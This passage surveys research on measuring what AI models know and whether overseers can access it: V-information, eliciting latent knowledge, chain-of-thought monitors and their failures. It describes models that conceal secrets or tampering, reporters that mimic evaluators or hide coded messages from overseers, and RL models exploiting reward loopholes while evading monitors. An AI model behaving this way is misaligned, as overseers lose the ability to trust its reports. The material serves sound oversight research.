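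Garg also shows how a conditional measure can mislead when the data change. In one experiment, small transformers combined the results of several studies whose true effects varied by a hidden amount. On data where most of the variation came from noise within each study, the gain in R² from adding the activations to a linear probe on the noise levels fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The gain available from the full input also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the model still captured about 95% of it, so the drop did not show that the representation had got worse. An overseer who sees conditional V-information drop after deployment should therefore check whether the evidence has become weaker.

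### Language models as readers

Some newer tools use a second language model as the reader, which receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them. The second model is a very strong predictor with knowledge of its own. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two such tools on questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3 as both models, the tools averaged 64% and 38% accuracy. Llama 3 also scored 64% when it saw only the original text and the question.

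Li and colleagues then built a version of the domino problem that uses facts instead of physics. They trained the reader on biographies of invented people and gave it activations from a model that had never learned about those people. A reader that only translated the activations should have scored zero, but the readers scored between 12% and 50%, depending on the tool and the question. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, since the larger version of the dataset has at most ten possible values for each attribute. If the reader can recognise the same names in the input text, conditioning on the input would remove the rest of the effect, because the reader's own knowledge would help equally with and without the activations.

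The reader can also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, a problem called text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by asking what the model will do next. Another language model splits a piece of written reasoning in two, then writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first. In their tests, training on these questions improved the reader more than any other change they made. A good enough reader might still predict the second part by reasoning from the first, as in the domino problem.

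### Whether the model uses the fact

Christiano proposes a different criterion, under which a model knows X only when it behaves differently depending on X to get a lower loss. He accepts that this is not yet well defined, but it fits the vault example from Christiano and colleagues. The model has to take the tampering into account to predict correctly that the diamond will still appear on screen after a robbery.

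To find out whether a model uses a fact, an experimenter has to change how the model represents the fact and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A correlation between the behaviour and the fact is not enough. For example, a model that only has to redraw the standing dominoes will produce different pictures for rows that will fall and rows that won't, simply because the gaps differ.

In the two-sign example, the experimenter could run a model on (+1, +1) and on (+1, −1), then repeat the first run, replacing its stored product with the one from the second. If the model relies on the stored product, its answer changes to "negative". If it computes the answer another way, the answer stays "positive", however easily a probe can read the product. To test whether the product lowers the loss, the experimenter can shuffle the stored products among many inputs. A model that relies on them will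 then be wrong about half the time.

*Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) combines V-information with interventions on four models that take speech as input and answer in text. It uses recordings with the same or nearly the same words but different tones of voice. Linear probes on one model, DeSTA2.5-Audio, recovered the full one bit of information about whether a speaker was asking a question or making a statement. When asked directly, the model answered "statement" for every clip. Another model, Audio-Flamingo-3, had 1.55 of about 2 bits of information about the speaker's emotion in one dataset, but its answers named the correct emotion for only 57% of clips, averaged across four emotions. Both models score high on V-information, but by Christiano's criterion DeSTA2.5-Audio doesn't know that it is hearing a question, at least for this task.

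Peng and Nuchged then took the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as questions and statements, and added it to the activations for individual clips. This made the matching answer more likely in all 18 combinations of model and task that they tested. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the share of angry clips that the model labelled angry rose from 37% to 100%. But large enough edits also caused wrong answers on some clips from the opposite class, so the edits biased the models towards one answer without making them better at telling the classes apart. Peng and Nuchged also chose a late layer where the model's own output weights already separated the classes best, so it is not very surprising that the edits shifted answers in the intended direction. The results show that the activations can influence the answer, but not how much they do so without edits.

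### When the map does the work

A model rarely stores a fact in one place, so experimenters usually need a map that turns activations into a set of variables. They apply the map, swap the value of the variable they care about, reverse the map and let the model continue. If the outputs change as some simple algorithm predicts, they conclude that the model implements that algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of outputs that match the algorithm's predictions after such swaps.

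*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test becomes trivial if the map can be any reversible function. Under the paper's assumptions, one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it. These are mainly that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Roughly, the map can then work like a lookup table. It identifies the inputs from the activations, finds the algorithm's output after the swap, and supplies activations that produce that output. The map is then doing the algorithm's work, much as the strong reader works out how the dominoes fall.

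The experiments go further than the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, the model has to name the recipient in a sentence where one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The nonlinear map also failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data, which suggests it had memorised a good deal.

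A causal test therefore needs a restricted family of maps, just as V-information needs a restricted family of predictors. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the model encodes the fact linearly. In other cases, they know of no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Experimenters can at least repeat the test with new inputs and on an untrained copy of the network. If the test succeeds equally well on the untrained copy, it is no evidence that training taught the model to use the fact.

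### Whether too much credit does any harm

Demski argues that, for safety, it is fine for a definition of knowledge to include too much. The danger is that a model knows something people don't, so a reporter does no harm by also stating facts the model never worked out. If this is right, an overseer could skip much of the work of separating the model's knowledge from the reader's.

The argument holds for one of the two terms in the inaccessible remainder, I_U(X→Y) − I_V(X→Y), where V represents the overseer and U a stronger reader. With a fixed baseline, enlarging U can only increase the remainder, which errs on the side of caution. Enlarging V reduces it. If V includes abilities the overseer lacks, facts the overseer would miss are dangerously counted as accessible.

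If U is generous, the remainder may never come close to zero, and the overseer then can't tell a model that is hiding something from one that never noticed it. Demski also points out that a reporter required to state everything one could infer might need unlimited computation.

Whether the extra credit matters also depends on what the overseer wants to find out. It doesn't matter to the vault's owner whether the model or the reader worked out that the diamond is gone, but it matters to an investigator who wants to know whether the model concealed the theft. Suppose a strong reader can infer tampering from the activations in all of 100 cases, while the model had recognised it in 60 and reported it in 50. If the investigator treats everything the reader can infer as the model's knowledge, the model seems to have concealed 50 cases. It concealed only 10, because it hadn't recognised the tampering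 in the other 40.

Demski's argument also assumes that the extra statements are true, and current tools produce many false ones. Bauer and colleagues found that an activation reader asked to name a secret word was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left an answer for fewer than one case in five. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a similar problem with natural language autoencoders, in which one model learns to describe activations in words and another learns to reconstruct the activations from the description. The descriptions include false claims about the input text, at a rate that does not fall with training. Log loss would penalise a confident false answer, but it does not protect an overseer who only reads the descriptions.

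Too much credit can also make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a monitor can read both the vault system's plan and its activations, but detects tampering only by following the plan. It would catch every case in a test with simple plans, but miss tampering in plans that only the model understands. If the activations also reveal the text of the plan, their V-information about tampering in the test would be as high as possible, but their conditional V-information given the plan would be zero. From that zero, the overseer could tell that the test had not shown the activations to be useful.

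## Estimating accessibility when labels are few or missing

The vault examples so far have used known probabilities. A real overseer has to estimate V-information from examples that each pair some evidence with the right answer. Even with thousands of correct labels, the estimate can be rough.

### What a large sample guarantees

Given N labelled examples, one can replace each average in the definition of V-information with an average over the sample. This gives the empirical V-information, Î_V. Xu and colleagues prove that if every log probability a predictor in V can state lies between −B and B nats, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

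|I_V(X→Y) − Î_V(X→Y)| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

The square-root term allows for an unlucky sample. B limits how far one odd example can move the average. If B is 5, no predictor may give any outcome a probability below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. At 90% confidence, δ = 0.05, so with 10,000 examples the term is 10 × √(5.99/10,000) ≈ 0.245 nats, or 0.35 bits. In the vault, the overseer's flag provides 0.140 bits and perfect knowledge of tampering provides 0.469, so the error could be larger than the information the flag provides. Reducing the term to 0.05 bits would take about 500,000 examples.

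The theorem also covers continuous quantities, whose densities can exceed 1. The log probability of a yes-or-no fact is never above zero, which halves the range. A similar argument then gives half the error, which is still 0.18 bits. Rare events increase this error, because a predictor can assign a probability of 0.001 only if B is at least 6.9.

R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family V, which measures how easily V can fit noise. To find it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each example, finds the predictor whose log probabilities line up best with the signs, and averages that best match over many draws. R_N is zero for a family with a single predictor, because random signs cancel out on average, but it stays high for a family that can memorise any sample, however large N is. For many families, R_N shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

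The complexity term can be large even for a modest family. Suppose a guard can follow any one of 1,000 checklists. Massart's lemma, a standard result for finite families, bounds R_N by B√(2 ln 1,000/N), so with B = 5 and 10,000 examples the term can be as high as 0.74 nats. The entropy of a yes-or-no fact is at most 0.69 nats, so the guarantee is uninformative. Arguments designed for finite families give tighter bounds, but they don't extend to neural networks.

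Xu and colleagues derive an explicit error bound for linear predictors of a numerical fact. If the evidence and the number both lie within 1 of zero, 10,000 examples give an error of at most 0.32 nats with 90% confidence. The bound depends on the length of the activations but not on their number of dimensions, which is convenient when they have thousands. For activations of length 100, the bound is about 550 nats. Rescaling them to length 1 brings it back to 0.32, but the theorem also caps the predictor's weights, so predictors that use the rescaled activations can respond only a hundredth as strongly to the original ones.

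Such bounds are loose because they cover every predictor in V at once. Measuring a single fixed predictor is far easier. The flag's gain varies across cases with a standard deviation of 0.66 bits, so scoring the overseer's rule on 10,000 fresh examples would estimate its average gain to within about 0.01 bits. If the baseline is correct, that gain is a lower bound on the V-information, but showing that no other predictor in V does better is much harder.

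V-information has to be estimated on examples that were not used to train the probe. With 100 training examples and 4,096 activations, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels exactly, so the V-information estimated on those same examples equals the full entropy of the labels even when the activations are pure noise.

Even an exact value of V-information would describe the best predictor in V, which the overseer may never find.

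### An overseer who is still learning

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, propose a measure that depends on the data an agent has seen. The agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible setting of its parameters. After seeing a labelled dataset d, it updates the prior by Bayes' rule and predicts by averaging over all the settings, weighted by their new probabilities. Write p(y|d) for its prediction without the evidence and p(y|x,d) for its prediction with it. The Bayesian mutual information is

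I(X→Y | d) = E[−log₂ p(Y|d)] − E[−log₂ p(Y|X,d)].

The averages are over what actually happens, not over what the agent expects to happen.

In the earlier example, tampering always makes the video's timestamp one second late. Suppose a guard has a list of 1,000 possible signs of tampering. Only the late timestamp is a real sign, and each of the others appears at random in 10% of situations. The guard knows that tampering occurs 10% of the time and at first considers each sign equally likely to be the real one. About a tenth of the signs are present in any situation, so before seeing any labels the guard always gives tampering a probability of about 0.1 and learns almost nothing from the evidence. A false sign matches whether tampering occurred in 82% of situations, so after 50 labelled situations the expected number of false signs that have matched every time is only 0.05. By then the Bayesian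 mutual information has risen to nearly 0.469 bits, the value the V-information had from the start.

Bayesian mutual information can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell give an example in which X and Y are independent, but the agent begins with a slight belief that they match. If each variable has two equally likely values and the agent gives a match a probability of 2/3, its average loss is 1 bit without X and 1.085 bits with it, so X is worth −0.085 bits. The agent would not notice this, because the entropy of its prediction falls from 1 bit to 0.918. The best predictor in V would ignore X, but a real agent has to learn that X is useless.

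With unlimited data, and under some technical conditions, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent considers the true distribution possible. If it doesn't, the agent is misspecified, and the limit is V-information, where V is the set of predictors to which the prior gives some probability. V-information therefore measures the information a limited learner can use after seeing unlimited labels.

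To see what happens before that limit, Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 sample sizes, from a single example up to a whole collection of annotated text. The probes had to label parts of speech, or name the grammatical relation between two words, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. Their inputs came from three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), from simpler word vectors called fastText, or from random vectors. With plenty of English data, ALBERT's representations were the most informative. With very few examples of grammatical relations, the representations from all three language models had negative values, meaning that the probes did worse than a guess based on how common each label was, while the fastText vectors already helped. The best representation therefore depends on how many labels the reader has, which a single figure for V-information doesn't show.

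The probes used only the most probable parameter setting because averaging over every setting of a neural network is impractical. Using a single setting tends to produce overconfident predictions when examples are scarce, which may explain some of the negative values.

For an overseer with few examples, this measure is a better account than V-information, because a guard who has seen 20 labelled robberies may be far from the curve's limit. But it requires a prior, which would have to include the guard's experience, common sense and ability to learn a rule from one spoken sentence, and nobody knows how to write that down. Curves for probes that start with no knowledge of the task will probably underestimate people's abilities. Calculating the measure also still requires labels, since it averages over the true answers.

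### The circle of labels

Both measures need samples of Y, but nobody can label the facts an overseer most wants to know, so the overseer would already need access to such a fact to find out whether it is accessible.

A larger sample doesn't help. Suppose a certain pattern appears in the system's activations in 10% of hard cases, and the camera always shows a safe diamond. In one world, the pattern appears exactly when there is tampering. In another, it appears exactly when a light bulb is faulty, and tampering is just as common but independent of the pattern. The pattern carries 0.469 bits about tampering in the first world and none in the second. The overseer's data are the same in both worlds, so any estimate computed from them is also the same.

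Christiano and colleagues point out that training a reporter on cases people can judge, in the hope that it generalises, may produce either the direct translator or the human simulator. If the evaluators' labels are all correct, both reporters answer every training question correctly and have the same loss, so V-information measured on the training cases is the same whichever one training produces.

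Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator. If evaluators mislabel 1% of the training cases in a predictable way, the direct translator's lowest possible average loss against those labels is 0.08 bits, which it reaches by stating its answers with 99% confidence. The simulator reproduces the mistakes, so its loss can fall to zero.

Christiano had earlier described a more general version of this problem, which he called the instrumental policy. The model works out which answer to a question will give it the lowest training loss, and gives that answer. He thought this policy might well be simpler than honesty, because an honest model needs extra "last mile" machinery, whereas the instrumental policy only has to replace one question with another that the model can already answer. Trainers could also check that the model's answers are consistent and plausible, but a model that understands the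 checks can pass them. The instrumental policy does seem to waste computation, since it first works out what is true and then chooses what to say. But Christiano did not see how to exploit this without giving up the preference for simple models that makes machine learning work so well.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalise this worry as a theorem. They model the environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables that includes an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for every distribution the environment might have, and it is robustly capable on a set of distributions if its policy earns the highest expected score on each of them. An honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable. In training, the agent scores a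 point when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, which is based on what the evaluator can observe. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an "evaluation simulator", which generalises the human simulator to any evaluator.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions but makes some on at least one other distribution. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could return any of them. Under these conditions, the strategy may return the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

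The proof compares a goal that rewards the true answer with a goal that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both goals favour exactly the same policies on the training distributions. An agent that seeks agreement everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, so an indifferent strategy may return it. If it does, the agent will give false answers wherever the evaluator is wrong.

A companion theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. This result is stronger but needs further conditions, such as that the agent's answer affects nothing except its score.

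Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes, and that each question is about the value of one clearly named variable. The vault case is harder because its system and its guards may use different variables. If an agent has no variable that matches the question, it isn't clear what an honest answer would be.

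The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that training is indifferent between solutions that fit the data equally well, whereas real training methods favour some of these solutions over others. It shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how likely this is. The result also concerns feedback on behaviour, so it does not cover a strategy that inspects the model's internals. It rules out a guarantee of honesty, but experiments are needed to estimate the chances of success.

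Friedl and colleagues consider agents that give a single answer, but asking for probabilities would not avoid the problem. Log loss gives a forecaster a reason to state its real probabilities when the outcome becomes known. If the score depends on the evaluator's verdict instead, the forecaster does best by predicting the verdict.

### Proposals for telling the reporters apart

The Alignment Research Center, which published the report on the vault, offered prizes for training methods that would favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but described a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Its standard was strict, since a counterexample only had to be conceivable.

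One popular idea was close to maximising V-information. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the vault system's activations, and the reporter would earn a reward if its answers helped. Because the second AI has limited computing power, answers chosen more or less at random would not help it. But the reporter could send information in code, through its choice of words or through arbitrary answers to questions that humans can't settle. The second AI could learn the code, so the answers would have high V-information for it while the human overseer learned nothing. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make such codes harder to build. To show that the idea could fail even with these restrictions, the Alignment Research Center had to make the further pessimistic assumption that consistent answers still leave enough freedom for a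 code.

Trainers could also penalise sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Imagine a series of robberies in which the thief raises a screen in front of the camera more quickly each time, until the screen goes up between two frames. Little changes in the vault between the last robbery the camera catches and the first it misses, so the direct translator's answers hardly change, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". However, small changes in activations need not mean small changes in the world. If the system stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting "not" is a small edit that reverses the meaning, and an honest reporter would also have to change its answer suddenly.

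### From easy cases to hard ones

Researchers can test how reporters generalise by using hard questions to which the researchers already know the answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models that learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepted a sum whose first digit was one too high.

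They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's, where the models had learned to answer wrongly. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 at identifying the true answers, and one trained on the correct labels for Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best easy-to-hard probe recovered 75% of the gap between these two, which puts its AUROC at about 0.79.

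That is good evidence that truth can remain readable in a model that gives false answers. But each model was also trained to give true answers to Alice, which encouraged it to keep track of the truth. The experiment also tests a different confusion from the one in the vault. A probe trained on Alice's easy questions might learn "what the model is about to say" instead of "what is true". In the vault, the concern is that a probe might learn "what a human would believe", which a capable model might represent just as clearly as the truth.

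More recent tests are less encouraging. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on simple comparisons of numbers and applied it to harder tasks. The probe separated malicious computer commands from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. When the task was to judge whether comments by politicians and other public figures were factually correct, the probe's answers matched the comments' political leaning better than their accuracy.

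On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, the probes from all the methods also assigned about as much confidence to the opinions, which have no agreed truth value, as to the maths. An overseer therefore could not reliably use confidence to decide when to trust a reporter.

### Consistency in place of labels

Some methods use no labels and instead look for answers that are consistent with each other. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, trains a probe on pairs made of a statement and its negation. It favours probes that assign the two statements probabilities close to zero or one that add up to one, as they should if the probe tracks truth.

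Many properties other than truth also satisfy the consistency test. A probe that accepts every left-leaning claim and rejects every right-leaning one is consistent. So is one that accepts whatever a careful human would believe, if that human never believes both a statement and its negation. Consistency also can't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true". Mallen and colleagues used correct labels to decide this when they trained probes on all their data, and Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. These "label-free" results therefore depend on at least one bit of information from labels.

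When Mallen and colleagues trained contrast-consistent search on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions. When they trained it on all the questions, including those the models answered wrongly, it recovered only 15%. The same change reduced a related method's recovery from 54% to 36%.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that such methods pick out whichever feature is most prominent in the model. They gave a model pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. Combining several probes, or combining easy labels with consistency, helped in some tests but not reliably. The tests did not include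 methods that fine-tune the whole model, which might do better.

Another approach is to check a model's answers against those of other models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict what other participants say. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question are then used as training examples. The paper proves that a slightly modified version of its scoring method is incentive-compatible, which means roughly that participants do best by answering truthfully.

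Peer prediction guarantees usually require the other participants to be truthful too. If three reporters in the vault example are all human simulators, their answers predict one another perfectly, but none reveals tampering that a human would miss. Peer prediction works better when participants' errors are independent, but reporters trained by the same evaluators are likely to share errors.

### Secrets that models keep

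A model may also be able to state a fact but have learned not to. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using various tools. Text-only methods did best, succeeding more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings. Tools for reading activations also helped, but less.

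A model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so the activations recorded during the refusal may not contain it. If they don't, the choice of X (the activations to read) matters more than the choice of V (the family of predictors) in V-information terms, because a stronger predictor can't recover information that is absent from its input.

Planted secrets can also give a false impression of how well a tool works. For one of their secrets, Cywiński and colleagues first trained the model on such a narrow set of examples that its activations were always biased towards the secret. This made the activation tools look far more effective in an earlier draft of their paper. They corrected the problem by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

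*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) provides a more natural test, using Chinese language models that give false answers on censored subjects. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers caught falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. Linear probes trained on unrelated data offered an alternative that takes less compute. Fine-tuning the models on general examples of honesty was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers.

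These results suggest that an overseer with ordinary tools can often access knowledge that a model withholds, even without labels on that subject. They are much weaker evidence about the vault, because the censored facts are ones that people already know how to state and that the models have probably read many times, so they don't need to be translated into human terms.

### Asking for a better evaluator

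*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tries to use the simulator instead of avoiding it. During training, each prompt includes a description of the evaluator and its weaknesses. After training, the prompt describes an evaluator better than any in the training data. If the model has learned how answers vary with the quality of the evaluator, it may extrapolate to answers that are closer to the truth.

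In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answers to simple additions were right, and received a reward for wrongly agreeing with the user. Its training prompts stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the model was then told that its evaluator was not suggestible at all, it wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. The results varied a great deal between runs, and three of the nine did not learn to respond strongly to the description.

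This test required fairly mild extrapolation. The reward for correctly rejecting a wrong answer was always 1, and s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so honesty earned more reward than agreement in about half of the training cases. The model mainly had to learn which descriptions went with which kind of reward. In the vault, no evaluator in the training data can detect the most sophisticated tampering, so the model has no comparable cases to learn from.

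A second experiment trained a model only on politically slanted articles, labelled by their slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the method reversed less than half of the drop caused by the biased data.

### When a check is only expensive

All these experiments depend on researchers having answers that the method under test lacks. Overseers can sometimes get such answers by checking directly. For example, a guard who can't tell from the video whether the diamond is safe may be able to open the vault and look. Under Christiano's rule of direct checking, such a fact is accessible even if checking it every time would be impractical.

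A few expensive labels on hard cases can be more useful than thousands on easy ones. If tampering occurs in 10% of hard cases, 44 inspections have a 99% chance of finding at least one tampered case. The direct translator will have reported the tampering and the human simulator won't have, so one such case can distinguish them. About 400 inspections would measure either reporter's average gain to within 0.08 bits. The inspected cases must be a random sample of the hard cases, and the system must not be able to predict which cases will be inspected.

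The number of inspections needed grows quickly as the event becomes rarer. If tampering has a probability of 0.001, a 99% chance of finding one case takes about 4,600 inspections. For some facts, such as what Alice is thinking, no inspection can reveal the answer. An overseer with only easy labels can then give only a range that covers every reporter consistent with those labels. In the vault example, that range runs at least from −0.096 bits for the human simulator to 0.469 bits for the direct translator.

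## What measurements with real monitors show

The shortage of labels matters less when researchers study oversight on tasks they can grade themselves. Many such studies use a chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that judges another model's output by reading its written reasoning. A monitor is easy to measure as an overseer because, unlike a person, it doesn't tire or learn from earlier cases when experimenters run it on thousands of them.

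### The ideal monitor and the practical one

Anwar and colleagues write X for the prompt alone, Z for the reasoning, O for the output and Y for the attribute in question, such as cheating. The monitored model follows a policy π, which gives each possible output a probability π(O|X,Z). A grader g gives the probability that an output has the attribute. The ideal monitor knows both, and averages the grader's verdict over everything the model might produce after that reasoning:

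m(Y|X,Z) = Σₒ π(o|X,Z) · g(Y|X,o).

If a line of reasoning leads to a cheating program 70% of the time and an honest one otherwise, the ideal monitor gives cheating a probability of 0.7. A practical monitor has to replace π with its own prediction q of the output, and g with its own judgment v.

The benefit of the reasoning is the ideal monitor's accuracy minus that of an ideal monitor that sees only the prompt. It is never negative, and the bound from the vault example limits it to at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)), where I(Y;Z|X) is the information, in nats, that the reasoning adds to the prompt.

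A short argument gives a lower bound on the gain than the published one. Let a be the answer the monitor picks after reading the reasoning. Without the reasoning, it would pick the most likely answer given the prompt, so its accuracy would be at least p(a|x). The average gain from reading is therefore at most the average of p(a|x,z) − p(a|x). By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have Kullback–Leibler divergence K, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(K/2). The average divergence here is I(Y;Z|X), so by Jensen's inequality the average gain is at most √(I(Y;Z|X)/2), half the published bound.

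In the coin toss example, the witness is wrong one time in ten, so the witness's report carries 0.37 nats. The published bound allows a gain of 86 percentage points, although only 50 points separate a guess from certainty. The tighter bound allows 43, and the true gain is 40. Both bounds are most useful when the information is close to zero, because they then guarantee that no monitor can gain much from the reasoning.

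Experimenters can estimate I(O;Z|X), the information the reasoning carries about the output, without any labels. This quantity has to be positive for the reasoning to help, but a positive value is not enough. Anwar and colleagues split it into two parts:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|X,Y).

The second part is information about features of the output unrelated to the attribute, such as the variable names in the earlier example. Even a positive I(Y;Z|X) may not raise accuracy. For example, the vault's flag carries 0.140 bits but never changes which answer is more likely.

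### Two ways for a monitor to go wrong

Let ε be the average divergence, in nats, between the ideal monitor's probabilities and the practical monitor's. Anwar and colleagues prove that the two monitors' accuracies differ by at most √(2ε), and that ε is no larger than the sum of an information gap and an elicitation error.

The information gap is the average divergence between π and q, so it measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning. Suppose a model's notes contain the phrase "same approach as for the dates task", and the model always follows this phrase with a program that has the test answers written into it. A monitor that has never seen the dates task assigns equal probability to a cheating program and an honest one. It would recognise the cheating program on sight, but it can't predict it from the notes. Here the information gap is 1 bit and the elicitation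 error is zero.

The elicitation error is the average divergence between the grader's verdict and the monitor's judgment of the same output. Suppose the notes contain the line "return 7 when the input is 12". The monitor can now predict the program exactly, but it mistakes the line for a legitimate special case and assigns cheating a probability of 0.1. The information gap is zero, and the elicitation error is −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits.

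These errors have different remedies. Showing the monitor examples of this model's reasoning, paired with the outputs that followed, would close the information gap. A more capable monitor, more time to think or a better-worded question can reduce the elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models. They also point out that a model monitoring itself has no information gap if it predicts outputs with its own policy. That would help an automated overseer, but a person would still have to decide whether to trust the model's verdict on itself.

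The sum is only an upper limit, because some errors about the output don't affect the verdict. A monitor that can't predict which of two naming styles a program will use has an information gap of 1 bit but may still judge cheating perfectly. How much a given divergence matters therefore depends on which attribute the monitor is judging.

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the possibility that facts are easier to decode from the reasoning than from the output, which is the advantage V-information measures.

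### What one monitor's score says about its family

A monitor with fixed weights and a fixed prompt is a single predictor. If V is a family that contains it, the monitor's average reduction in log loss relative to the best prompt-only predictor in V is a lower bound on I_V(Z→Y|X), because V may contain a better predictor. The baseline must be the best prompt-only predictor in V, since a weaker one would inflate the reduction.

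Most studies report accuracy instead of log loss. To convert a yes-or-no verdict into bits, one can count how often each verdict is right and use those frequencies as probabilities. If an attribute is present half the time and the monitor errs equally often in both directions, 60% accuracy corresponds to only 0.03 bits, 75% to 0.19, 90% to 0.53 and 99% to 0.92. When the attribute is rare, accuracy alone is a very poor guide to usable information, because a monitor that clears every plan at the vault is right 90% of the time but provides 0 bits.

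*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) avoids that problem by multiplying a monitor's sensitivity, the share of bad cases it catches, by its specificity, the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. The vault's flag scores 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.69. Unlike V-information, this product doesn't depend on how common tampering is. That makes it a fair way to compare monitors, but it doesn't measure how much an overseer learns in deployment.

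The same paper treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the evaluated model, independent of the monitor's capability. That is true of the mutual information I(Y;Z|X), but a score from an actual monitor depends on both models. The paper mainly used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the monitor and also reports results with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two monitors of about the same size could easily agree, so their agreement would be little evidence of how well a much weaker or stronger monitor would do.

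*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses human readers as the reference. It scores reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its output). The paper treats the result as a lower bound on what monitors in general could achieve. This is reasonable for a monitor that can do everything a human reader can, but a monitor may be better than people at some kinds of reasoning and worse at others.

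### Monitor accuracy during training

Anwar and colleagues also kept a monitor fixed while the model it read kept learning. They used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks whose reward had a loophole. In the coding task, the reward depended on two tests the model could see, and a hidden third test checked whether the program worked in general. In the maths task, any negative number earned the reward, as did the right answer. In the third task, the model translated theorems into the formal language Lean 4 and earned the reward if its statement compiled, even if it had no content. The monitor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, read the prompt and the reasoning and judged whether the model was using the loophole. Each result is an average over three training runs.

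Rewarding the model only for task performance sharply reduced the monitor's accuracy in the maths and Lean tasks, even though nothing in the training encouraged the model to evade the monitor. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor reduced its accuracy further, in all three tasks (coding, maths and Lean). A third reward, for mutual information between the reasoning and the output, kept the monitor's accuracy high in coding and maths. In those two tasks it nearly matched a reference method, which used correct labels to reward reasoning that led the monitor to the right verdict. The improvement was less clear in the Lean task.

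V was the same single monitor throughout, so its accuracy changed because the distribution D of what it read changed. An overseer who measures access to a fact and then trains the model further therefore has to measure that access again.

The estimate of mutual information needs no labels. For each output, it compares the probability the model gives that output after the reasoning that preceded it with the average probability after 16 samples of reasoning for the same prompt. The estimate can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits per output. Because it uses the monitored model's own probabilities, a high value shows that the model can use its reasoning, not that anyone else can. Anwar and colleagues suggest that one could use the monitor's probabilities instead, which would bring the estimate closer to V-information for that monitor, but they expect this to be harder to estimate and optimise.

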